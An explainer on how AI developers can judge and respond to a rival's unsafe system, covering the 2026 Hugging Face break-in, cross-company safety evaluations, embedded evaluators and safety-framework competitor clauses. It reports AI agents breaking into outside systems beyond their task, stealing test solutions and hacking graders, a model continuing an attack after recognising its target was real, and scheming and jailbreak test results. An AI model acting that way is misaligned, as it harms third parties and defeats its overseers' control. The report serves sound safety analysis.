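# What an AI developer should do when a competitor deploys a system it believes is unsafe

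## What is the problem, and what choices does a developer have?

An AI company sometimes believes that a competitor has deployed a dangerous system. It cannot order the competitor to withdraw the system, and outsiders are wary of its warnings because it would usually gain customers from a withdrawal. But its engineers build similar systems and may understand the danger sooner than a regulator or journalist could. Drug makers and banks have faced similar problems. The problem has become pressing in AI because a handful of companies are racing to build more capable models, and each watches the others to judge how cautious it can be without falling behind.

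The question mainly concerns frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the best known. The definition of "frontier" is partly a matter of convention, and California adopted one in a 2025 statute, SB 53. According to *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a summary by the law firm Goodwin, a frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a broadly usable model with more than 10^26 computing operations (a one followed by 26 zeros). Developers with annual revenues above $500 million have additional duties. The state's technology department must advise the legislature every year on whether to update these definitions, which seems wise, since the computing power that distinguishes a leading model today will probably soon be ordinary.

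Deployment means making a model available for use, whether to the public, to selected customers or to the developer's own staff. A model that no customer can reach may still write the company's code and run its experiments, and if it has tools and a network connection, it can affect other people's computers. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), California requires a large developer to publish how it weighs its safeguards before deciding to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company. A safeguard is any measure that lowers the chance of harm from a model, such as training it to refuse certain requests, filtering out misuse, monitoring what it does or protecting its files from theft. Most frontier developers have published safety frameworks, which are policies that set out which dangerous abilities they test for and which safeguards those abilities require.

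### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. An agent is a model that uses software tools to work through a multi-step task without a person directing each step. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that the agents had copied solutions to the test it had set them. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that the intruder had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials but, as far as the company could tell, had not tampered with any public model.

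OpenAI had reduced safeguards for the test to measure the models' full capabilities. One of the models was GPT-5.6 Sol. The more capable one was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release and shut off afterwards. OpenAI's customers had therefore never used the most dangerous system involved, and a competitor that judged OpenAI only by its products would have missed it.

The best-known reply from a competitor was *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’*, dates it to 12 September. Amodei argued that all frontier developers should act as if the incident had happened to them, rather than treat it as one company's failure. He worried that within six to twelve months a group of agents with the same faulty aims and greater abilities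 could take over computers across the internet, so he proposed a plan for slowing AI development. He also admitted that similar, less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which its Claude models had gained access to the systems of three outside organisations in total. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the most serious, in which the model reached a database holding several hundred rows of a real company's data. Anthropic judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' aims, because it had wrongly told the models that they were working inside a closed simulation. That explains much of what happened, but one of the three models recognised that its target was real and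 carried on.

### What makes a system unsafe

A system can be unsafe because people misuse it, because it fails by accident, or because it pursues aims its makers did not intend. Misuse requires a person with a bad purpose, such as a fraudster who has a model write convincing letters to pensioners. In an accident, nobody wants the harm, as when a medical assistant gives the wrong dose or an agent deletes a customer's files through a misunderstanding. Researchers call unintended aims misalignment. A misaligned system may be competent and persistent, but it pursues the wrong goal, or pursues the right goal by means its makers would have forbidden.

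Even the people closest to an event can take weeks to tell these apart. Hugging Face at first took the break-in for misuse, an attack by someone using an AI model. It wondered whether the attacker had tricked a commercial model into cooperating or had used a freely downloadable one with no restrictions. OpenAI initially treated the break-in as mainly a security problem. By September it had changed its view, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* attributes the intrusion to models resorting to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. Anthropic put most of the blame for its own incidents on a badly configured test.

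The diagnosis matters to a competitor because the remedies differ. Better filters and closer checks on customers can reduce misuse, and a developer can often add them in days. A configuration error may take an afternoon to correct once somebody points it out. Misalignment is harder to fix because it comes from what the model learned during training, and the developer may not know how to remove it. Giving a rival a list of phrases to block would help if criminals were abusing its chatbot, but would do little if its agents were cheating on their tasks.

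### Absolute and marginal risk

Developers also disagree about how to measure the danger. Absolute risk is the total likelihood and severity of harm from a system. Marginal risk is the harm the system adds to a stated baseline of what would happen without it.

Suppose a town has ten shops selling fireworks and an eleventh opens. Over a year, twelve people injure themselves with fireworks from the new shop. Ten of them would have bought similar fireworks from another shop and hurt themselves anyway. The new shop's absolute toll is twelve injuries, but its marginal toll, compared with the town before it opened, is two. The marginal toll depends on the baseline, and compared with a town that has no fireworks shops, it is twelve. If all eleven shops do similar business, each owner can truthfully say that closing would prevent only a couple of injuries, even though fireworks from the eleven shops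 injure more than a hundred people a year.

A developer judging a competitor's model has to make the same calculation with much worse data. If a fraudster can already get equally good help from a model that anyone can download, a competitor's weak misuse filter adds little marginal risk, even if it looks careless. This reasoning applies poorly to accidents and misalignment, where the harm comes from the system itself and not from a user who could switch to another model. For those harms, marginal risk is nearly as large as absolute risk. If OpenAI had called off its July test, there is no reason to think that another company's agents would have broken into Hugging Face that week instead.

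### Why the case is hard

Self-interest is the most obvious difficulty. A company that warns about a rival stands to gain if people believe the warning, and its audience knows that. Amodei acknowledges that Anthropic's past statements about risk have drawn accusations of hype and of regulatory capture, which means bending public rules to suit a private firm. His September essay drew similar suspicion. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial pressure can produce a race to the bottom, in which developers weaken their safeguards because others have or may. But a slowdown tends to preserve the leader's advantage, and Karpf pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public.

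Karpf also noted that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX had responded favourably to the proposal. Their support is some evidence that the proposal didn't serve Anthropic alone, although a general slowdown might benefit all the leading firms at the expense of newcomers. The firms' motives have no bearing on whether the danger is real, so the sensible response to a self-interested warning is to ask for evidence that someone without a stake can check.

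Such evidence is mostly inside the rival company. *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), published when OpenAI released its technical report in August, reports that the company saw its models escaping their test environment in late May. On 16 July, Hugging Face, the victim, could not say whose model had attacked it. Earlier accounts had suggested that one or two agents were involved, but METR, a third-party evaluator (an organisation outside the developer that tests models or inspects safety practices), found that roughly 700 had attacked Hugging Face over six days (*Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident*, Washington Examiner, 2026).

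METR's investigators learned this because OpenAI gave them access, though within narrow limits. beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reproduces their account, which describes three people working at OpenAI's premises over a total of six days, mostly on a single week of events. A competitor is unlikely to get even that much access.

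A competitor's information may also go out of date. *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026) reports that in September OpenAI was still reviewing its records and had notified dozens of outside parties of misbehaviour by its models. By 18 November it was monitoring its models across most internal and external uses and had strengthened its safeguards for training and testing, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). A warning based on what outsiders knew in July would have understated the problem in September and might have described safeguards that OpenAI had replaced by November.

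Even a company with good evidence has no power to act on it directly. Amodei could commit Anthropic to the first step of his plan, giving outside evaluators the kind of continuing access that employees have, but he could only call on governments to require this of other developers. Governments may not have the power either. Constantin reported that European rules might not cover the model that OpenAI blamed for the break-in.

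A developer can also easily have the same fault as the competitor it accuses and not know it. The earliest of Anthropic's incidents took place in April, three months before the Hugging Face affair became public. Anthropic did not know about its incidents until it began its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and neither of the two affected organisations it managed to reach had noticed anything. If Anthropic had denounced OpenAI on 22 July, it would have been condemning a rival in good faith for something its own models had also done, though less severely.

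Other AI companies have had similar problems. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* mentions that Meta disclosed incidents in which its models reached real organisations during tests. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented dozens of cases of agents defying their developers' intentions across all the major AI companies. A developer with the same fault is in a weaker position to accuse a competitor, but its warning can be more useful, because a company that has found the problem in its own records can tell others where to look. Anthropic did urge other developers to carry out the same review.

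### The available responses

A developer that believes a competitor's system is unsafe can:

- warn the competitor privately and offer help;
- notify a regulator;
- support insiders who speak up;
- go public;
- loosen its own safeguards to keep up;
- pause its own training or release, alone or together with others.

The developer can also carry on as before. This is probably what happens most often, if only because outsiders don't hear about suspicions a company keeps to itself.

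These choices reflect three broad positions. A developer that cooperates treats the unsafe system as a shared problem and works with the competitor to fix it. A developer that competes puts its own competitive position first, keeping to its release plans and, if need be, lowering its safeguards. A developer that escalates brings in outside pressure, from a regulator, the press or the public, to force the competitor to change.

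The positions describe a company's stance towards its rival, and a single action can serve more than one of them. A private warning stops being cooperative if the sender sets a date for making it public. A company that pauses alone may hope that others will follow, but it has no partner to cooperate with yet, and its rivals may pull ahead. In his reply, Amodei combined two of the positions by inviting other developers to agree on common limits and asking governments to compel those that would not match Anthropic's first step.

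## How can a developer know that a rival's system is unsafe?

To decide that a rival's system is unsafe, a developer usually has to establish that the model can do something dangerous and that its safeguards are too weak to prevent this. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a policy brief from the research organisation GovAI, explain why companies can get both wrong. They were writing about companies that lower their own safeguards because a rival's seem weaker, which they think can increase the total risk. But a company that wants to warn people about a rival has to answer the same questions.

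The first question is whether the rival's model has crossed a capability threshold, the level of a dangerous ability at which a safety framework calls for stronger safeguards. Developers find this hard to judge even for their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it applied a stricter tier of safeguards before it had determined whether the model had reached the threshold for them. An outside developer has less evidence and may have to rely on research papers and press releases, which can omit information, report tests that differ from the developer's own, or exaggerate what the model can do.

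The second question is whether the rival's safeguards are weaker. Companies keep some safeguards confidential, and others, such as checks before release, may not show in a model's answers. Two companies can also train their models differently and get equally good protection. Williams and colleagues add that companies seem to lack rigorous methods for measuring how well their own safeguards work, so there is little reason to trust their estimates of anyone else's.

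Williams and colleagues worry about errors that make a rival look worse than it is. A company that overestimates what a rival's model can do and underestimates the rival's safeguards will see a danger that isn't there, and it has a commercial reason not to look hard for its mistake.

### Testing the rival's product

The most direct evidence comes from using the product. A developer can send the same request to a rival's chatbot many times and publish the prompts so that others can repeat the test. This works best for detecting misuse risks. If the chatbot gives detailed help with a fraud on forty attempts out of fifty, its safeguards against that fraud are weak. A refusal is harder to interpret, because the tester could see much the same message whether the model learned to decline or a filter outside the model caught the request.

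The rival also controls access to its system. Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* reports that Anthropic barred OpenAI from its tools in August 2025 because OpenAI's programmers had allegedly broken its terms of service by using Claude while building new GPT models. A competitor testing a model for safety flaws can look much like one trying to copy it. Getting written permission avoids this confusion but alerts the rival to the tests.

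In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to run their internal safety tests on each other's public models, and both published their results in August. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 through Anthropic's public API and compared them with its own GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Both companies relaxed some external safeguards that would have interfered with the tests. The tests therefore measured the behavior of the models themselves, which can differ from what customers see in the finished product.

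In OpenAI's tests, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all got perfect scores when a user tried to coax a secret password out of the model. The Claude models did worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. On questions meant to catch invented facts, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the time, while o3 and o4-mini refused less often but made up more facts. o3 and Sonnet 4 had the lowest overall rates of scheming, which means deceiving people or secretly working against them.

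Anthropic also looked for flattery, self-preservation, help with human misuse and abilities that could undermine safety tests in OpenAI's models, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models*. VentureBeat reported that both companies found that reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, resisted jailbreaks better than general chat models such as GPT-4.1.

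OpenAI warned readers not to draw sweeping conclusions. It knew its own models better than Anthropic's and had barely adapted its tests. It had also chosen difficult situations, which do not show how often a model misbehaves in ordinary use. The prompts in one set of tests came from people who had searched for weaknesses in particular models, so they may have missed weaknesses in other models. OpenAI's automatic grader also made errors. In one jailbreak test, the Claude models matched o3 only after OpenAI accounted for these errors, which a company hoping to embarrass its rival might not have checked for.

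The results also became outdated quickly. OpenAI launched GPT-5 in early August, before the two companies published their findings, so Anthropic's results were for models that OpenAI had already begun to replace.

Even a fair and current test of a public product can miss the main danger. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Some of the worst risks come from models that only the company's staff use, and those risks depend on how well the company monitors the models and how it responds to warning signs. Customers can't see the models, the monitoring or the response. A model may also behave differently when it detects a test.

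### Published safety reports

Safety reports cover some of what customers can't see, but the company decides what goes into them. METR has reviewed parts of two Anthropic risk reports with access to non-public material, and its reviews show how a competitor reading such a report could think a system is safer or less safe than it is.

A bad argument that a system is safe is weak evidence that it is unsafe. For example, in its February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. The argument relied partly on a survey of how staff used the model, which had a small sample and coarse questions, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had seen only the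 report. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests and the absence of any public sign that the model had automated a key field. A competitor that spotted the flaws in the survey might have wrongly concluded that the model was dangerous.

The August report erred in the reassuring direction. In the published version, Anthropic said AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version that was less certain. In that version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's own leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

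In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic's public wording was defensible, yet a competitor that relied on it could have underestimated how fast the company's research was progressing. This matters because faster research leaves less time to make each new model safe.

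### Outside evaluators and governments

A third-party evaluator can correct some of these distortions, but it usually works on terms that the developer sets. In June 2026 METR (2026) published an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the Hugging Face break-in the following month. OpenAI gave METR access to the final model, to a version without guardrails, and to the model's raw reasoning. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve what it published. METR's measurement of the model's ability on software tasks depended heavily on how it detected and treated cheating. With hindsight, the cheating looks like an early sign of the behaviour that led OpenAI's agents to steal test solutions in July. A competitor could have learned from the evaluation that the model cheated, but it could hardly have predicted an attack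 on another company's servers.

An evaluator can also examine several rivals at once. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR assessed the risk of rogue deployments, in which AI agents inside a company begin to operate outside its control. It reported that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions it marked. This approach helps a worried developer because one group asks every company similar questions, and nobody has to make an accusation first.

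Government testers have no competing product to sell, so their findings attract less suspicion than a rival's. Williams and colleagues mention a 2024 evaluation in which Britain's AI Security Institute tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release and compared it with the previous version. Such a comparison can show whether a company's models are becoming more dangerous, but testers would have to run the same tests on its competitors' models to show whether the company is more careless than they are. After the joint evaluation, OpenAI said the British institute and its American counterpart could help standardise such tests.

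### Embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator works inside a developer, ideally with much the same access as an employee. Under Amodei's September plan, these evaluators would check that a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. He compared them to the supervisors who sometimes work alongside a bank's own staff.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that METR had started to receive such access. Anthropic said that it wanted evaluators to understand its systems as well as it did, and that they shouldn't hold shares in the company they evaluate. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees received company equipment and workspace. Anthropic can require METR to redact certain sensitive findings, but Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants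 s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) notes that it cannot veto METR's conclusions.

METR spent 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October, studying how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It examined internal records and interviewed about 15 employees, but did not try the unreleased models itself. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that this estimate is very uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models.

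Outsiders can't do much to narrow that range. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. So Anthropic most wants to keep the evidence from competitors, who would be among the readers best able to interpret it. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

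Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks it is too early to talk of auditing AI systems. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful system would try to undermine human control, and a model may score well on an alignment test only because training taught it to game the test. If the science of AI safety were mature, a competitor might accept an evaluator's verdict, much as investors rely on an auditor's signature. But if Cotra is right, a verdict presented without evidence is an informed opinion. It deserves some weight, but if it is wrong, another expert would struggle to say where.

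OpenAI's arrangements are narrower than Anthropic's. On 16 November, its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results. Goodfire will study how models work internally, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert the controls on them, and whether anyone would detect it.

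Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the conditions on Apollo's work. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the findings.

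Transluce is due to start a six-week assessment pilot with OpenAI in early December 2026. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that Transluce will take no payment and will control the text of its report, though OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information. Transluce will see at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally. It could report its findings on such models to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but it cannot publish them. This is a serious gap for competitors, because the most capable model in the Hugging Face break-in was also an internal one.

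Altman had promised outside researchers "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the pilot as much more restrictive, and Transluce agrees that its own access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of evaluators but thought OpenAI seemed to be retreating from its pledge. Developers have some reason to be cautious about granting access. METR disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models earlier in 2026 and later probed its public systems, although it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

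### Incident reports

Unless one of the rival's employees comes forward, the strongest evidence may be an incident that has already happened. The Hugging Face break-in revealed things about OpenAI's agents that outsiders would have struggled to learn from the company's public products. Amodei described agents that attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the software grading them.

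Counting incidents is a poor way to rank companies on safety. Anthropic found its own incidents only because it searched its past test records. A company that searched none of its records would have had nothing to report and looked safer. An incident count is therefore hard to interpret unless the company also discloses how many runs it searched and what it was looking for.

Competitors also can't learn much from an incident about the next one until someone has diagnosed it. A week after OpenAI's disclosure, METR published a list of questions that outside investigators should answer when agents defy human intentions, along with the access they might need. Competitors abroad are even harder to observe. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) welcomed White House steps to set up an incident-reporting hotline with China. Such a hotline might at least let the two governments exchange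 information that their companies would not share.

### How much to trust an alarm

When a rival's system fails a developer's reasonably good test, the probability that the system is unsafe depends on how common unsafe systems are. The following numbers are invented.

Imagine 1,000 AI systems, of which 10%, or 100, are unsafe. The test correctly flags 80% of the unsafe systems, which makes 80. It also wrongly flags 15% of the 900 safe ones, which makes 135. The test has flagged 215 systems in all, and only 80 of them are unsafe:

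0.10 × 0.80 / (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.15) = 0.08 / 0.215 ≈ 37%

The alarm raises the probability that the rival's system is unsafe from 10% to 37%. But a developer that publicly accused every flagged rival would be wrong more often than right.

A second test with the same accuracy would help a lot if its errors were unrelated to those of the first. Of the 80 unsafe systems, 64 would fail again, along with about 20 of the 135 safe ones, so a system that failed both tests would be unsafe about 76% of the time. But if both tests relied on the same faulty grader, the second failure might add almost no information. After a first alarm, a developer therefore has good reason to look for a different kind of evidence, such as an outside evaluation or an incident, before running more prompts of the same type.

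The starting figure of 10% also depends on what "unsafe" means. If it covers any system that has ever defied its developer's intentions, the true share may be far higher, since METR has found such cases at all the major companies. An alarm would then probably be correct, but it would be little evidence that this rival was worse than the others. If "unsafe" covers only systems that could cause a catastrophe, the share is presumably much smaller, and more of the alarms would be false.

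A false alarm becomes more likely when several companies are watching the same rival. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that six companies examine a safe system, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly concluding that it is dangerous. The chance that all six get it right is 0.9^6, or about 53%, so there is about a 47% chance that at least one raises a false alarm.

When any member of a group can act alone, the member most likely to act is the one that has most overestimated the case for acting. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called this the unilateralist's curse. Even a careful, well-intentioned member can happen to make the largest error.

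The companies could reduce this risk by comparing their evidence before any of them acts, or by requiring at least two of the six to reach the same conclusion independently. In this example, the second rule would cut the chance of a false alarm from 47% to about 11%. A company that cannot consult the others can still consider why they have stayed silent. Their silence is a reason to doubt its own reading if they have probably seen the same evidence, but a much weaker one if it knows something they don't.

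Requiring agreement makes companies more likely to miss a real danger. Suppose each company has only a 30% chance of noticing a dangerous system. At least one of the six will notice it about 88% of the time, but two or more will notice it only about 58% of the time. Whether the extra caution is worth it depends on what action would follow. A mistaken private question to the rival does little harm, so one company's suspicion may be enough to justify it. A public accusation is hard to take back, so it calls for stronger evidence.

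## What have AI developers promised to do?

A developer that believes a rival's system is dangerous may already have said publicly how it would respond. Most of these promises are in the companies' safety frameworks, and they mainly concern what a developer may do with its own safeguards.

A safety framework consists largely of if-then commitments. For example, if tests show that a model could help an amateur make a biological weapon, the company has to screen out requests for such help and protect the model's files from theft. Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones within months, according to Anthropic's (2026) announcement of version 3.0 of its framework. By October 2025, Williams and colleagues had counted thirteen organisations with a framework, including xAI, Nvidia and the Shanghai AI Lab.

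California, New York and the European Union have begun to require frontier developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, but Anthropic and OpenAI address these legal duties in documents separate from their voluntary frameworks. When OpenAI (2026) published its document in May, it said that its voluntary Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach. A company can rewrite a voluntary framework fairly easily. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the board must approve changes in consultation with an oversight body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and Anthropic must publish the new version by the day it takes effect.

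An if-then commitment may require a cautious company to stop work on a model until its safeguards are ready, while a careless rival releases a similar model without them. Several companies have therefore added a competitor clause, which makes their own safeguards or pauses depend on what rivals do.

### OpenAI's Charter and Preparedness Framework

In its 2018 Charter, a short statement of principles that predates safety frameworks, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start helping any safety-conscious project that came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before OpenAI did. AGI roughly means AI that can do most valuable work at least as well as people.

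OpenAI promised to help a rival that is ahead only if that rival takes safety seriously. The promise gives no guidance about a careless rival, and it may even be a reason to keep racing against one.

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from 2023, had no clause about competitors. The April 2025 version has one, under the heading "Marginal risk". It applies when another developer builds or releases a model with "High" or "Critical" capability in an area that OpenAI tracks, without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's. The tracked areas are biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves AI. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that a Critical model in cybersecurity can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

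In this situation OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires in the area concerned, provided that it:

- rigorously confirms that the rival has such a model and lacks comparable safeguards;
- judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- publicly acknowledges the change;
- keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and shares information to support this claim.

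Suppose OpenAI's filter blocks 98% of dangerous requests in some test, and the filter on an equally capable rival model blocks 60%. The last condition would prevent OpenAI from lowering its rate to 60%, but not to 65%. Whether 65% was acceptable would depend on OpenAI's own assessment of the overall risk.

Fortune (2025) reported that the clause attracted criticism when it appeared. A detailed critique from the same month, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, criticized the clause less than the rest of the document. The critic did not trust OpenAI to stay more protective than its rivals, but thought a promise to announce any change and share evidence was better than no promise. The clause might also make it easier for OpenAI to admit that its safeguards were inadequate. The critic objected more to the ordinary standard, which required safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk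 without explaining how much assurance would be sufficient. That standard was so flexible that OpenAI may never need the exception.

OpenAI must announce any use of the clause, so its use should be easy to spot. Six months after OpenAI introduced the clause, Williams and colleagues still discussed it as a possibility and cited no case of its use. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was tightening its safeguards rather than loosening them. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, announced stronger monitoring and security after the Hugging Face incident and early signs that its Astra model might reach the Critical level. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that the new monitoring added about 20% to computing costs and that OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. When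 OpenAI declared Astra its first Critical model on 1 September, it was still referring readers to the April 2025 framework.

### How Anthropic's promise changed

Anthropic's original 2023 policy let the company loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a clearly bad actor was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent unless it was stopped. AI also had to be useful for stopping the bad actor, and Anthropic would act only in consultation with government authorities. A rival with a poor misuse filter would not have come close to meeting these conditions.

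In October 2024, Anthropic widened the exception, and Williams and colleagues found that the wording was still in version 2.2, from May 2025. The exception applied if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards, and this posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic might then lower its own safeguards, because its contribution to the total risk would be small. If it did, it would acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and "invest significantly" in persuading the US government to regulate.

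The first sentence of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described a "public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risks acceptable. A footnote contained an exception that this sentence did not mention.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, removed the opening promise. It separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says of the industry-wide measures that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". They include security strong enough to stop state-backed attackers from stealing a model, which the research organisation RAND calls Security Level 4.

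*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, describes this as a change of starting point. Under the old policy, Anthropic started with a high level of future safeguards and could lower it if rivals did not adopt similar ones. Now it starts with a lower level and will raise it only if other companies do the same or if it has a clear lead. Existing safeguards did not change.

Anthropic's main reason was a collective action problem, in which each company's best choice depends on what the others do. It argued that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace of development, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic admitted that this had not happened yet, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

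Anthropic also said that its original plan had partly failed. It had hoped that when a model crossed a threshold, the evidence would persuade other companies and governments to act, but it often could not tell whether a model had crossed one. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests were not enough to show that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they finished. The US government had also become less interested in AI safety, and some of the safeguards Anthropic expected to need looked impossible for one company. RAND, for example, had judged the highest of its own security standards, Level 5, "currently not possible".

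Williams and Freund report that Anthropic also argued that its old policy gave it a reason not to declare that it had crossed a threshold, because crossing one could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

### Did Anthropic break a promise?

Critics complained that Anthropic had let people believe its pause commitment was binding and then dropped it when it became inconvenient. According to Williams and Freund, many readers understood the commitment as binding, and Anthropic failed to correct them. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, acknowledged that its biggest change was the move away from an implied promise to pause. Some people think the old commitment was stronger than Anthropic now suggests.

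A footnote made Anthropic's commitment conditional from the start, as its defenders can point out, but Anthropic did not use it. Under version 2.2, Anthropic could have lowered its safeguards if a rival had passed, or was about to pass, a threshold without equivalent protection, and it would then have had to lobby the US government. Instead, it rewrote the policy in anticipation of a situation that it said had not arisen. Anthropic had kept the right to amend the policy, but anyone who relied on the first sentence still has good reason to feel misled and to read the new commitments with more suspicion.

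Williams and Freund began with a rather negative view of the change and ended with a more favourable one. They thought that Anthropic could have:

- kept its promise, paused when necessary and fallen behind;
- kept the promise and relied on the exception, which would have tempted it to argue that any extra risk was small;
- dropped the promise and explained why.

They preferred the last of these, partly because they had always doubted that Anthropic would pause. They also valued two new requirements. Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months on its public models and its most important internal ones, and it must publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap and grade itself against the roadmap's goals.

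However, they warned that the change made Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would have attracted attention and perhaps regulation, and admitting to high risk in a report will not have the same effect. Other companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's and might now weaken them without adding new transparency. Anthropic could also have promised to do more on its own, such as set a minimum budget for its safety goals or hold a board vote before deploying its most capable models.

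### Anthropic's current commitments

Anthropic has amended the policy four times since February. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026, and *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) still linked to it as the current policy on 12 November. Appendix A of version 3.4 sets out what Anthropic will do in three scenarios involving competitors.

If Anthropic has or will imminently have a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it must make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay development and deployment until it can, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.

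If Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments, it must match or exceed their overall level of protection, and it will delay if necessary to do so.

In the remaining scenario, which Anthropic calls "general upleveling", a competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost. Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay anything.

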